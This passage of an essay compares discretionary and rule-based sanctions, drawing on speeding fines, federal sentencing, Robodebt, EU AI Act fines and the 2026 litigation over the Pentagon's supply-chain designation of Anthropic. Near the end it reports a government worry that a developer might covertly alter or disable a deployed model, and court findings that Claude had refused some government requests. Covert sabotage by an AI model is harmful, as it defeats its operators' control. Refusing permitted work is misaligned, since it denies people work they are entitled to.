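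Discretion had worse results on Florida's highways. In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Goncalves and Mello (2025) studied about 1.7 million speeding tickets from 1,960 highway patrol officers. State law sets the fine by the driver's speed, but an officer can write down a lower speed than the true one. Nearly a third of all speeding tickets in the state are for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below a point where the fine rises by $75. Tickets for 8 mph over and 10 mph over each make up less than 1% of the total.

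Some officers give this discount often and others never do, even when they patrol the same area on the same shift. Goncalves and Mello used these differences to estimate the effect of a larger fine. An extra $125 lowered a driver's chance of committing another traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points. If officers could no longer give discounts, the overall rate of reoffending would fall by 2.2%.

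About half of that gain comes from fining more drivers heavily, which a legislature could also achieve by raising the fines. The other half comes from the officers' choice of whom to spare. They tended to give the full fine to drivers who were more likely to reoffend, but those drivers responded least to it. For example, suppose that among 1,000 of the worse drivers, 400 would reoffend after a discount and 390 after a full fine, while among 1,000 better drivers, 350 would reoffend after a discount and 330 after a full fine. Full fines would then prevent 10 offences among the worse drivers and 20 among the better ones.

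Goncalves and Mello think the officers may have been acting on an ordinary notion of fairness, that the worst drivers deserve the largest fines, and they do not claim that this aim is illegitimate. Their result counts against discretion only as a means of preventing offences. The California regulators adjusted penalties in ways that let them punish less, while the Florida officers seem to have had a different aim. The value of discretion therefore depends on the enforcer's aims as well as the enforcer's knowledge.

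### Federal sentencing before and after *Booker*

American federal courts offer a natural experiment because they moved from binding rules to structured discretion almost overnight. In 1984 Congress set out to reduce unjustified differences between sentences, and a new Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines that gave a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record. Judges had to stay within the range except in limited circumstances. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this system violated the right to a jury trial because judges were raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory, and two decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom.

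Federal courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so over many cases the judges in one courthouse should see a similar mix of defendants. If their average sentences differ by more than chance would explain, the judges are probably the reason. Ryan Scott applied this method to the federal district of Massachusetts and found that the judge's influence on the sentence more than doubled after the Supreme Court's decisions, according to the summary in *Federal Sentencing after Booker on SCOTUS Blog* (2010).

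One district might be unusual, but Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants across the country to their judges. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern, and Yang estimated that differences between judges had doubled. Differences can double and still be small. If one judge's average sentence fell from 48 months to 46 and a colleague's rose from 52 to 54, the gap would double from four months to eight while the court's average stayed at 50, but defendants would have more reason to worry about which judge they get.

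Advisory guidelines still influence sentences. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2025, judges imposed 49.7% of sentences within the guideline range, according to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* (2025). Judges have mostly used their discretion to be lenient. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared how far judges in the same city strayed from the guideline minimum. Law360 notes that those judges went below the guideline range nearly 21 times as often as above it.

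Published factors may do little to produce agreement among officials who can weigh them as they like. *Weighted Noise*, a study of the ratings American examiners give banks, found that examiners treated even fairly objective issues as matters of judgment and gave too much weight to the most subjective ones. A marketplace that publishes a list of factors for its moderators could have the same problem, which is another reason to also publish a cap.

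### Did racial gaps grow?

The evidence on race is less settled. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) found that the gap in sentence length between Black and white defendants grew by two months after *Booker*, or 4% of the average sentence. The gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision, who had never sentenced anyone under binding guidelines. Judges appointed earlier may have kept following the guidelines out of habit.

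Starr and Rehavi, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, found no evidence that racial disparity had increased. They followed cases from arrest to sentence and compared those before and after the legal change to separate its effect from longer trends. Fischman and Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, concluded that judges' discretion probably reduced racial disparities, and that mandatory minimum sentences, which judges generally cannot go below, had contributed to the disparities.

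Researchers disagree partly about what to hold constant. Many studies compare defendants who faced the same guideline minimum, but that minimum depends on the charges and on facts established during the case. If prosecutors charge Black defendants more severely for the same conduct, this comparison hides the difference. Fischman and Schanzenbach objected to such controls because *Booker* itself could have changed them.

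The U.S. Sentencing Commission's own figures have varied widely. *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision* gives the figures from the Commission's 2010 report, and Gilna's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Report* gives those for 2012–2016. The Commission published the most recent figures in 2023.

| Period | How much longer Black defendants' sentences were |
|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | about 5% |
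| After *Booker*, in the 2010 report | about 15% |
| 2012–2016 (men) | 19.1% |
| 2017–2021 (men) | 13.4% |
| 2017–2021 (men, prison sentences only) | 4.7% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the Commission changed its method. The last two rows cover the same years and differ only in whether they include people who received probation. Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to receive probation. Even a modest difference in probation rates can produce a sizeable gap in average sentences. Suppose everyone who goes to prison gets 50 months, but 10% of white defendants and 5% of Black defendants get probation, which counts as zero months. The averages are then 45 and 47.5 months, a gap of about 6%, even though all the prison sentences are the same length.

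The evidence that differences between judges increased is therefore stronger than the evidence for any increase in racial disparity. Enforcement can become less predictable without becoming more biased, since judges may differ in ways unrelated to race.

### The person who supplies the facts

Critics of the binding guidelines argued that the guidelines had shifted discretion over sentencing to prosecutors rather than removing it. If a rule ties the sentence to the charge, whoever chooses the charge largely determines the sentence. A prosecutor can make that choice in private before trial, often while negotiating a guilty plea, whereas a judge has to announce a sentence in open court and can face an appeal.

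Advisory guidelines reduced this power but did not end it. Suppose the guidelines recommend 30 months, and the prosecutor could add a charge with a mandatory minimum of 60. Since *Booker*, the judge may go below 30 months if the prosecutor omits that charge, but usually cannot go below 60 if it is included. Yang found that prosecutors responded to judges' new freedom by bringing charges with mandatory minimums against Black defendants. Some of the extra disparity after *Booker* may therefore have come from prosecutors' use of rigid rules rather than from judges' discretion.

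The Florida officers do something similar when they write down 9 mph. They have no authority to change the fine for a given speed, so they alter the speed they record. In Los Angeles County, restaurant inspectors deduct points from 100 for each violation, and the public sees only a letter grade. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) describes a suspicious cluster of scores at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. The county responded in 2017 with another rule that deducts further points when a restaurant has more than one four-point violation.

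An enforcer that wants automatic penalties therefore has to protect the record that triggers them. The marketplace's request counter is hard to distort in this way because software keeps it, much harder than the log of medical emergencies would be if a moderator decided what went into it.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to find and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, applying a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The debt notices weren't strictly sanctions, since they demanded money back instead of adding a penalty, but they depended on an automatic finding that the recipient had done something wrong.

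Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme compared these with what recipients had reported and, where it had no better evidence, divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight. This assumed that people had stable earnings all year, as the expert witness Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation, but students and casual workers often do not.

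In a simplified example, a benefit pays $550 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight before the payment falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. One person works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight, loses the job and honestly claims the benefit for the other half. Another claims it all year and conceals $1,300 of earnings in each of two fortnights.

| | Worked, then claimed | Claimed all year and hid some work |
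|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $26,000 | $2,600 |
| Average per fortnight | $1,000 | $100 |
| Real overpayment | $0 | $1,100 |
| Overpayment according to the average | $5,850 | $0 |

Averaging makes it look as if the first person earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and was overpaid $450 each time. It also hides the second person's real overpayment, because an average of $100 a fortnight is within the allowance. The same calculation can therefore flag overpayments that didn't happen and miss ones that did, and it makes these errors consistently.

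The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $1,970 each. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in July 2023 that the scheme's method of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice and serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

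Robodebt had two faults that are easy to confuse. One was its rule for calculating debts from average income. The law required the government to use fortnightly income, so a debt based only on an average was unlawful however carefully anyone handled it. A rule that used actual fortnightly earnings would have corrected this fault. Without the software, a caseworker doing the same division by hand would still have demanded $5,850 from the first person.

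The other was the lack of adequate review before a notice went out. A reviewer who obtained the first person's payslips would have seen that the income came before the claim, and would have cancelled the debt. Lawful rules need this check too, because a program that used actual fortnightly figures would still make mistakes if an employer recorded a payment in the wrong fortnight.

Debts could be reviewed after they were raised, but each review corrected only one debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme carried on. People who did not understand the notice, or were too frightened to contest it, still had to pay. A marketplace that lets owners appeal suspensions would need to look for repeated reasons among the successful appeals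 and correct the rule, or the same error will keep affecting owners who never appeal.

### When the law forbids a fixed rule

A public body may be barred from replacing its judgment with a rule, even a good one. In England, Australia and other common-law countries, an official who is given a power to decide by Parliament must remain willing to use it. Courts say that an official "fetters" this discretion by following a policy so rigidly that no individual case could make a difference.

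The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board of Trade could make grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and it argued that the policy prevented the Board from considering its case properly. The House of Lords accepted that a body with many applications to handle could adopt a policy, even one precise enough to look like a rule, provided that it would listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because the Board had listened to its arguments.

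If a statute lets a regulator fine firms "such amount as it thinks fit", this doctrine would allow the regulator to publish a table of standard fines and have software propose one in each case. The regulator would probably act unlawfully if the software's figure were final and no official would consider a reason for departing from it. English courts also expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless there is a good reason not to, so the regulator could not make arbitrary exceptions either. Together these duties push public enforcers towards structured discretion.

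The doctrine does not stop a legislature from fixing a penalty itself, since the official then has no discretion to fetter. Fettered discretion was also not the main problem with Robodebt, because the law required officials to use real earnings rather than an average. American law allows agencies more room to settle recurring questions by general rule. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the government use a published grid to decide whether disability claimants could find other work, though claimants could still argue that the grid did not fit them.

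The doctrine limits the kind of commitment that Kydland and Prescott recommended. A regulator with statutory discretion cannot promise never to forgive, because it must hear each plea for forgiveness. If firms need such a promise to take a penalty seriously, the legislature has to make it. A private marketplace can usually bind itself through its contracts with owners, and could announce that it will not hear the oxygen agent's excuse.

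### Do uncertain penalties deter people more?

In laboratory experiments reported in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) kept the expected sanction constant and varied whether participants knew the sanction's size and probability. Uncertainty about either one increased deterrence. The paper concludes that the law should perhaps not always try to be as predictable as possible.

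A later experiment framed the choice as whether to speed on a road. Participants sped much less often when the expected cost of speeding rose, and committed significantly fewer violations when they did not know which enforcement regime was in force. They could vote on the regime, and were much more likely to speed when the one they voted for was used. Knowing the regime in advance may have helped them choose the one they could best exploit.

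The source of the uncertainty also matters. In surveys of several hundred students in Israel and the United States, respondents were less willing to comply when they were unsure what the law prohibited than when the law was clear but enforcement was uncertain, even though the expected sanction was the same. As Korobkin warned, people can read a vague norm as permitting what they want to do. If these answers reflect real behaviour, a marketplace that wants to exploit uncertainty should keep its limit clear and vary its inspections rather than set a vague limit and enforce it every time.

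Another experiment tested Becker's explanation for the common belief that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. He suggested that many offenders enjoy risk. As he predicted, participants who disliked risk responded more to severity than to certainty. But those who liked risk responded more to certainty only when punishment was so heavy and frequent that offending lost money on average.

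All these participants faced small or imaginary stakes. A large field trial has tested certainty of punishment on people with much more to lose. It compared ordinary probation with HOPE, a programme that began in Hawaii, in which people on probation take frequent drug tests and go to jail briefly and promptly for every violation. On ordinary probation, officers have more discretion over when to act, and violations may go unpunished for some time. The trial is one of the few randomised comparisons between near-automatic sanctions and more discretionary ones.

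Early results in Hawaii were impressive, according to the Marron Institute, and similar programmes spread across the country. Lattimore and colleagues then ran a trial of HOPE in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), they concluded that HOPE seemed unlikely to offer better outcomes at lower cost for most moderate- and high-risk probationers. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, reports an average of 0.50 new convictions for people in HOPE and 0.3 for those on ordinary probation, a statistically significant difference.

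HOPE changed the amount of drug testing as well as the certainty of punishment, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. It does suggest that swift and certain sanctions are not enough when people struggle to comply. For example, someone with an addiction may fail a drug test even when they know exactly what the punishment will be.

### From people to AI agents

The averaging error in Robodebt did not depend on human psychology, so it could recur wherever software judges AI agents. An agent that sends 2,400 requests in one hour and none for the rest of the day averages 100 an hour, and a program that checks only the average would find no violation. Discretion over the facts should also remain when AI models enforce rules, since a model that labels conduct "deceptive" can decide the penalty, just as a prosecutor can by choosing the charge.

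The Indian result depends on the cost of inspection. The regulator could not visit every plant often, so it had to choose its targets. A marketplace can count every request at almost no cost, so it gains nothing by choosing whose requests to count. Choosing targets would matter more for violations that are harder to detect, such as misleading product claims, where someone has to compare what an agent wrote with what it sold. California's savings could also carry over if compliance costs some owners more than others, but a platform that can impose fines at almost no cost has less reason to use them sparingly.

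Differences between judges would disappear on a platform that sends every case to one model, though the model's own verdicts could still vary.

The Florida estimates rely on drivers remembering their fines, so they are a poor guide to agents that keep no record between runs. The officers' apparent wish to punish the worst drivers is a human motive, but a model trained on their decisions could reproduce the pattern. HOPE's disappointing results may also be a poor guide, because agents do not suffer from addiction. An agent can still be unable to comply, for instance because of a software fault, and a more certain penalty would not repair the fault.

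The laboratory findings on uncertainty are the most doubtful to apply to AI agents, because they seem to depend on how people feel about risk and ambiguity. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017) analyses risk-neutral decision-makers, who are indifferent to added uncertainty about detection when it comes from changes in the enforcer's resources, and to added uncertainty about sanctions when it comes from legally irrelevant factors, such as a moderator's mood. The operator of a marketplace where owners run large, nearly risk-neutral fleets of agents should not expect unpredictable moderators to deter more violations than a fixed penalty of the same average size, unless experiments show that the agents themselves react to uncertainty as people do.

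## How the law sanctions AI developers

Companies that develop AI have revenue to lose, keep records and employ lawyers, so most doubts about whether penalties can influence AI agents do not apply to them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly capped these companies' penalties and let officials or judges choose the amount.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two main penalty clauses. Article 99 covers companies that supply or use AI systems, and national authorities mostly enforce it. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and only the European Commission can fine them. Under both clauses, each maximum fine is a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

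| Breach | Cap | Cap for a firm with €10 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 99) | 7% or €35 million | €700 million |
| Most other duties (Article 99) | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| Misleading information to authorities (Article 99) | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers (Article 101) | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |

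Article 99, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two figures. Article 101 has no such clause, so a start-up with €20 million in turnover could pay at most €1.4 million for a prohibited practice but up to €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover, for breaching a duty on general-purpose models.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, as it stands after amendments in July 2026, the Commission "may" fine a provider that broke its duties intentionally or negligently. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before deciding. A cap and a list of factors structure the Commission's discretion, but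 there is no formula for calculating the fine from those factors. Authorities have more discretion under Article 99, because they must consider all relevant circumstances as well as those it lists.

Suppose the firm with €10 billion in turnover publishes a required summary of its training data four months late. The Commission could take no action, fine the firm €500,000 or fine it €50 million, all well below the €300 million cap. Proportionality probably rules out a fine at the cap for a late document, but the firm cannot tell from the article whether it also rules out €50 million.

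Total penalties could also exceed any one of these caps. CMS, another law firm, assumes that if a general-purpose system is also high-risk, the Commission could add an Article 101 fine to an Article 99 fine. That would raise the developer's maximum from €300 million to €600 million. Article 75c, which the July amendments added, also provides for periodic penalties. At the ceiling, these would cost the developer about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million over a year.

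The caps also limit deterrence. If a provider expects to be fined for one breach in three, a fine of €300 million deters only breaches worth up to €100 million to it.

A provider that appeals an Article 101 fine takes a further risk, because the Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it. The Court therefore has much the same discretion as the body that imposed the fine.

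The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models took effect. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any, so providers have no past cases showing how it weighs the factors.

### A calculation in five steps

European privacy regulators have told companies much more about how they set fines. In 2023 their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, adopted guidelines for fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The higher of the GDPR's two caps is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

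The regulator first decides whether the conduct amounts to one infringement or several. It then sets a starting amount for the fine based on the type of infringement, its seriousness and the company's turnover. It raises or lowers that amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, such as past infringements or efforts to limit the damage. It then checks the total against the legal maximum. Last, it considers whether the fine is effective, dissuasive and proportionate, and may adjust it again.

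The second step contains most of the numbers. The table below shows the starting amounts under the GDPR's higher cap for a firm with €10 billion in turnover. The last column applies the same percentages to the AI Act's cap for model providers. This only illustrates what a similar method would do, since the guidelines do not govern AI Act fines.

| Seriousness | Share of the maximum | GDPR | Same share under Article 101 |
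|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | €0–40 million | €0–30 million |
| Medium | 10–20% | €40–80 million | €30–60 million |
| High | 20–100% | €80–400 million | €60–300 million |

A method like this would greatly help the firm with the late summary. If its lawyers expected a finding of low seriousness, they could plan for a starting amount of at most €30 million. The method would help a firm accused of a serious violation much less, because the top of the highest band is five times the bottom. In American federal sentencing, by comparison, the top of a guideline range is usually no more than 25% above the bottom.

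Each band also begins where the last one ends, so a regulator that judges an infringement slightly more serious need not impose a much larger fine. On a Florida highway, by contrast, one more mile an hour can make the fine jump. The regulator therefore has less reason to distort the facts to avoid a penalty it thinks too harsh. But it still decides how serious the infringement was and how much the other circumstances count, and the Board stresses that the calculation is more than arithmetic.

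### Should a company be able to compute its fine?

Companies have argued in court that the law must let them predict fines more precisely. In 2002 the Commission fined Degussa, a German chemicals company, €118 million for its part in a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. Competition law capped the fine at 10% of turnover and required the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. Degussa argued that this left the Commission almost unlimited freedom in setting fines, and so violated the principle that the law must define a penalty before anyone incurs it.

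In *Degussa v Commission* (2006), the EU's Court of First Instance disagreed. It held that a careful company with good legal advice could foresee how its fine would be calculated and the order of magnitude, but had no right to know the exact sum. It added that deterrence justifies stopping companies from working out in advance whether a cartel would still be profitable after the fine. The court reduced Degussa's fine to about €91 million on other grounds.

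As with the marketplace's suspensions, hiding the size of a fine helps deterrence only when the known fine would be too low. Even then, a company can calculate the largest fine it could face. A company with €2 billion in turnover knows that the 10% cap limits its fine to €200 million. If the authorities catch one cartel in four, its expected fine is at most €50 million, so uncertainty about the amount should not deter a risk-neutral company from a cartel worth €100 million. AI developers can make the same calculation with the caps in the AI Act.

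The Commission has since made its competition fines more predictable. Under guidelines it adopted in 2006, it takes up to 30% of the company's yearly sales of the affected product and multiplies this by the number of years the infringement lasted. For a cartel, it adds 15–25% of one year's sales. If a company sold €200 million a year through a cartel for four years, its fine would start at €150 million if the Commission used 15% for both parts, and at €290 million if it used the highest percentages. The Commission then adjusts this amount for other circumstances and may depart from the method altogether. Even so, the highest starting amount in this example is about twice the lowest, a far narrower range than a model provider can derive from Article 101 of the AI Act.

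A provider that receives one of the first fines under Article 101 of the AI Act could make a stronger version of Degussa's argument. The court relied partly on the Commission's record of earlier decisions, which companies could study, and no such record exists yet for Article 101 fines.

### Penalties in American states

California and New York cap their penalties at fixed sums. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a simple form of graduated sanction. In both states the attorney general decides whether to sue, and a court may set the penalty below the maximum.

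These caps are easy to understand but small for the companies they cover. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, compared with up to 3% under Article 101. New York's legislature originally passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, then amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

How much a developer can lose also depends on how a court counts violations, as it did with the programs that issued speeding tickets. If a company fails to publish a required safety document for 100 days, a court could count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or one for each day, with a maximum of $100 million. Until courts settle such questions, developers can be less sure of their maximum penalty than the published cap suggests.

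California's law also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they face a penalty if they do not follow it. The state thus enforces rules that each company writes for itself. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a rule of this kind for itself before any law required one. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The policy listed capabilities that would require stronger safeguards and fixed the consequence of lacking them. Because a pause would have been expensive, the pledge worked like an automatic sanction that Anthropic would impose on itself.

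Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Some safeguards that the most capable models would need, such as protection against theft by a well-equipped state, were probably beyond any one company. The science of testing models had also proved too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold.

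Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Both arguments have some merit. The company's reasoning is a case of time inconsistency, since the pledge lost its appeal once a race had developed. The reasoning may still be right, because a pause that merely hands the lead to a less careful rival could defeat its own purpose. But Anthropic could have addressed this with a rule, for example by promising to pause whenever two named competitors made the same promise. "A significant lead" is a standard, and the company that stands to lose from a pause decides whether it has such a lead.

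The episode also shows that a published rule does little to bind a developer that both writes and enforces it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required only its board's approval for changes, with no notice period during which the old pledge would stay in force. No outsider could block a change, whereas Ethereum's developers depend on operators to install any change to slashing.

### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

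On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss a different set of limits. The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Its agencies had used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic refused to give up those two restrictions.

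According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and prohibited military contractors from doing any business with the company.

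The parties dispute whether the designation was a sanction. The department presented it as protection against an unreliable supplier, while Anthropic called it retaliation for its public statements about AI safety. If it was a sanction, the norm it enforced was a purchasing policy, Hegseth's January order that every departmental AI contract allow any lawful use.

Hegseth had warned Anthropic three days earlier that there would be consequences if it refused, but the company could not tell which of two nearly opposite measures he would choose. One would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the other would treat it as essential to national security. The formal letter that followed gave the company thirty days to appeal, but it set no end date and had nothing like the cap in Article 101. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would have cost it billions of dollars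 in revenue in 2026.

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the case about 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

### The ruling in California

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. The judge took this to mean hidden attacks, and found that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

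Congress also required the secretary, before using the power, to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain to congressional committees which alternatives the department considered. Hegseth's documents stated that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but did not discuss any alternatives. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The regulations had not changed, although Michael said that departmental reorganisations had moved assessments of AI to his office.

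His four-page memorandum was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth publicly announced its conclusion. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic then filed evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. If the department had shown Anthropic the memorandum beforehand, the company could have corrected the mistake with a letter. The Commission must give a model provider that chance before fining it.

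The government then argued more narrowly that nobody can fully inspect a language model, so a supplier might hide a harmful change in a new version. It pointed to Anthropic's hostile statements in the press, and to an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to Michael, the company had also suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its restrictions. The judge answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it, and that many other suppliers could also sabotage an update.

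She also found signs that national security was not the real reason. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. That message makes more sense if the designation was meant to pressure the company than if officials suspected it of sabotage. An enforcer with discretion can offer to lift a penalty in return for something it wants, which is harder when a rule fixes the penalty.

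The court held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, exceeded its authority under the statute and acted arbitrarily. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against the decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. He agreed that national security must not end judicial review, but thought the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. The concern is reasonable even if Anthropic would never sabotage anything, because a commander may need to know beforehand whether a model will refuse a task.

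### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the supply of AI during a military conflict.

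On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the question was what Anthropic does.

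By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model after the department installed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

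Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law was meant to cover (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
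| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did the lack of notice violate due process? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The courts differ in the first two rows because the statutes are worded differently, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The next two rows are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same officials' conduct in the same week. The two rulings give companies different guidance on how far courts will protect them from discretionary sanctions.

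The disagreement over procedure may matter most for other developers. According to the petition for rehearing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated the department's procedural failings as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The California judge refused to assume this, since Hegseth might have decided differently with better information. If courts follow the majority, an official who has clearly made up their mind can skip a hearing with less legal risk than one who is undecided, even though a company needs the hearing more when the official is firmly convinced because of a factual mistake.

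The majority's broad reading of "manipulate" also makes it harder to predict which suppliers will be excluded. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so many suppliers could fall under the statute, and the secretary chooses which to exclude. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes a similar objection from Anthropic's petition of 13 October, that a law against hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The majority's supporters can reply that the secretary must still find the exclusion necessary for national security, although the courts have disagreed about how closely to check such a finding.

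On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request. The California injunction and the other designation both remain in place, so contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the department, but the rest of the federal government may use it.

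Neither court questioned the department's freedom to buy its AI elsewhere. In a preliminary order in March, Lin (2026) stated that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to another provider by lawful means. It could have ended the contract and removed Claude from its systems without calling the company a risk to national security.
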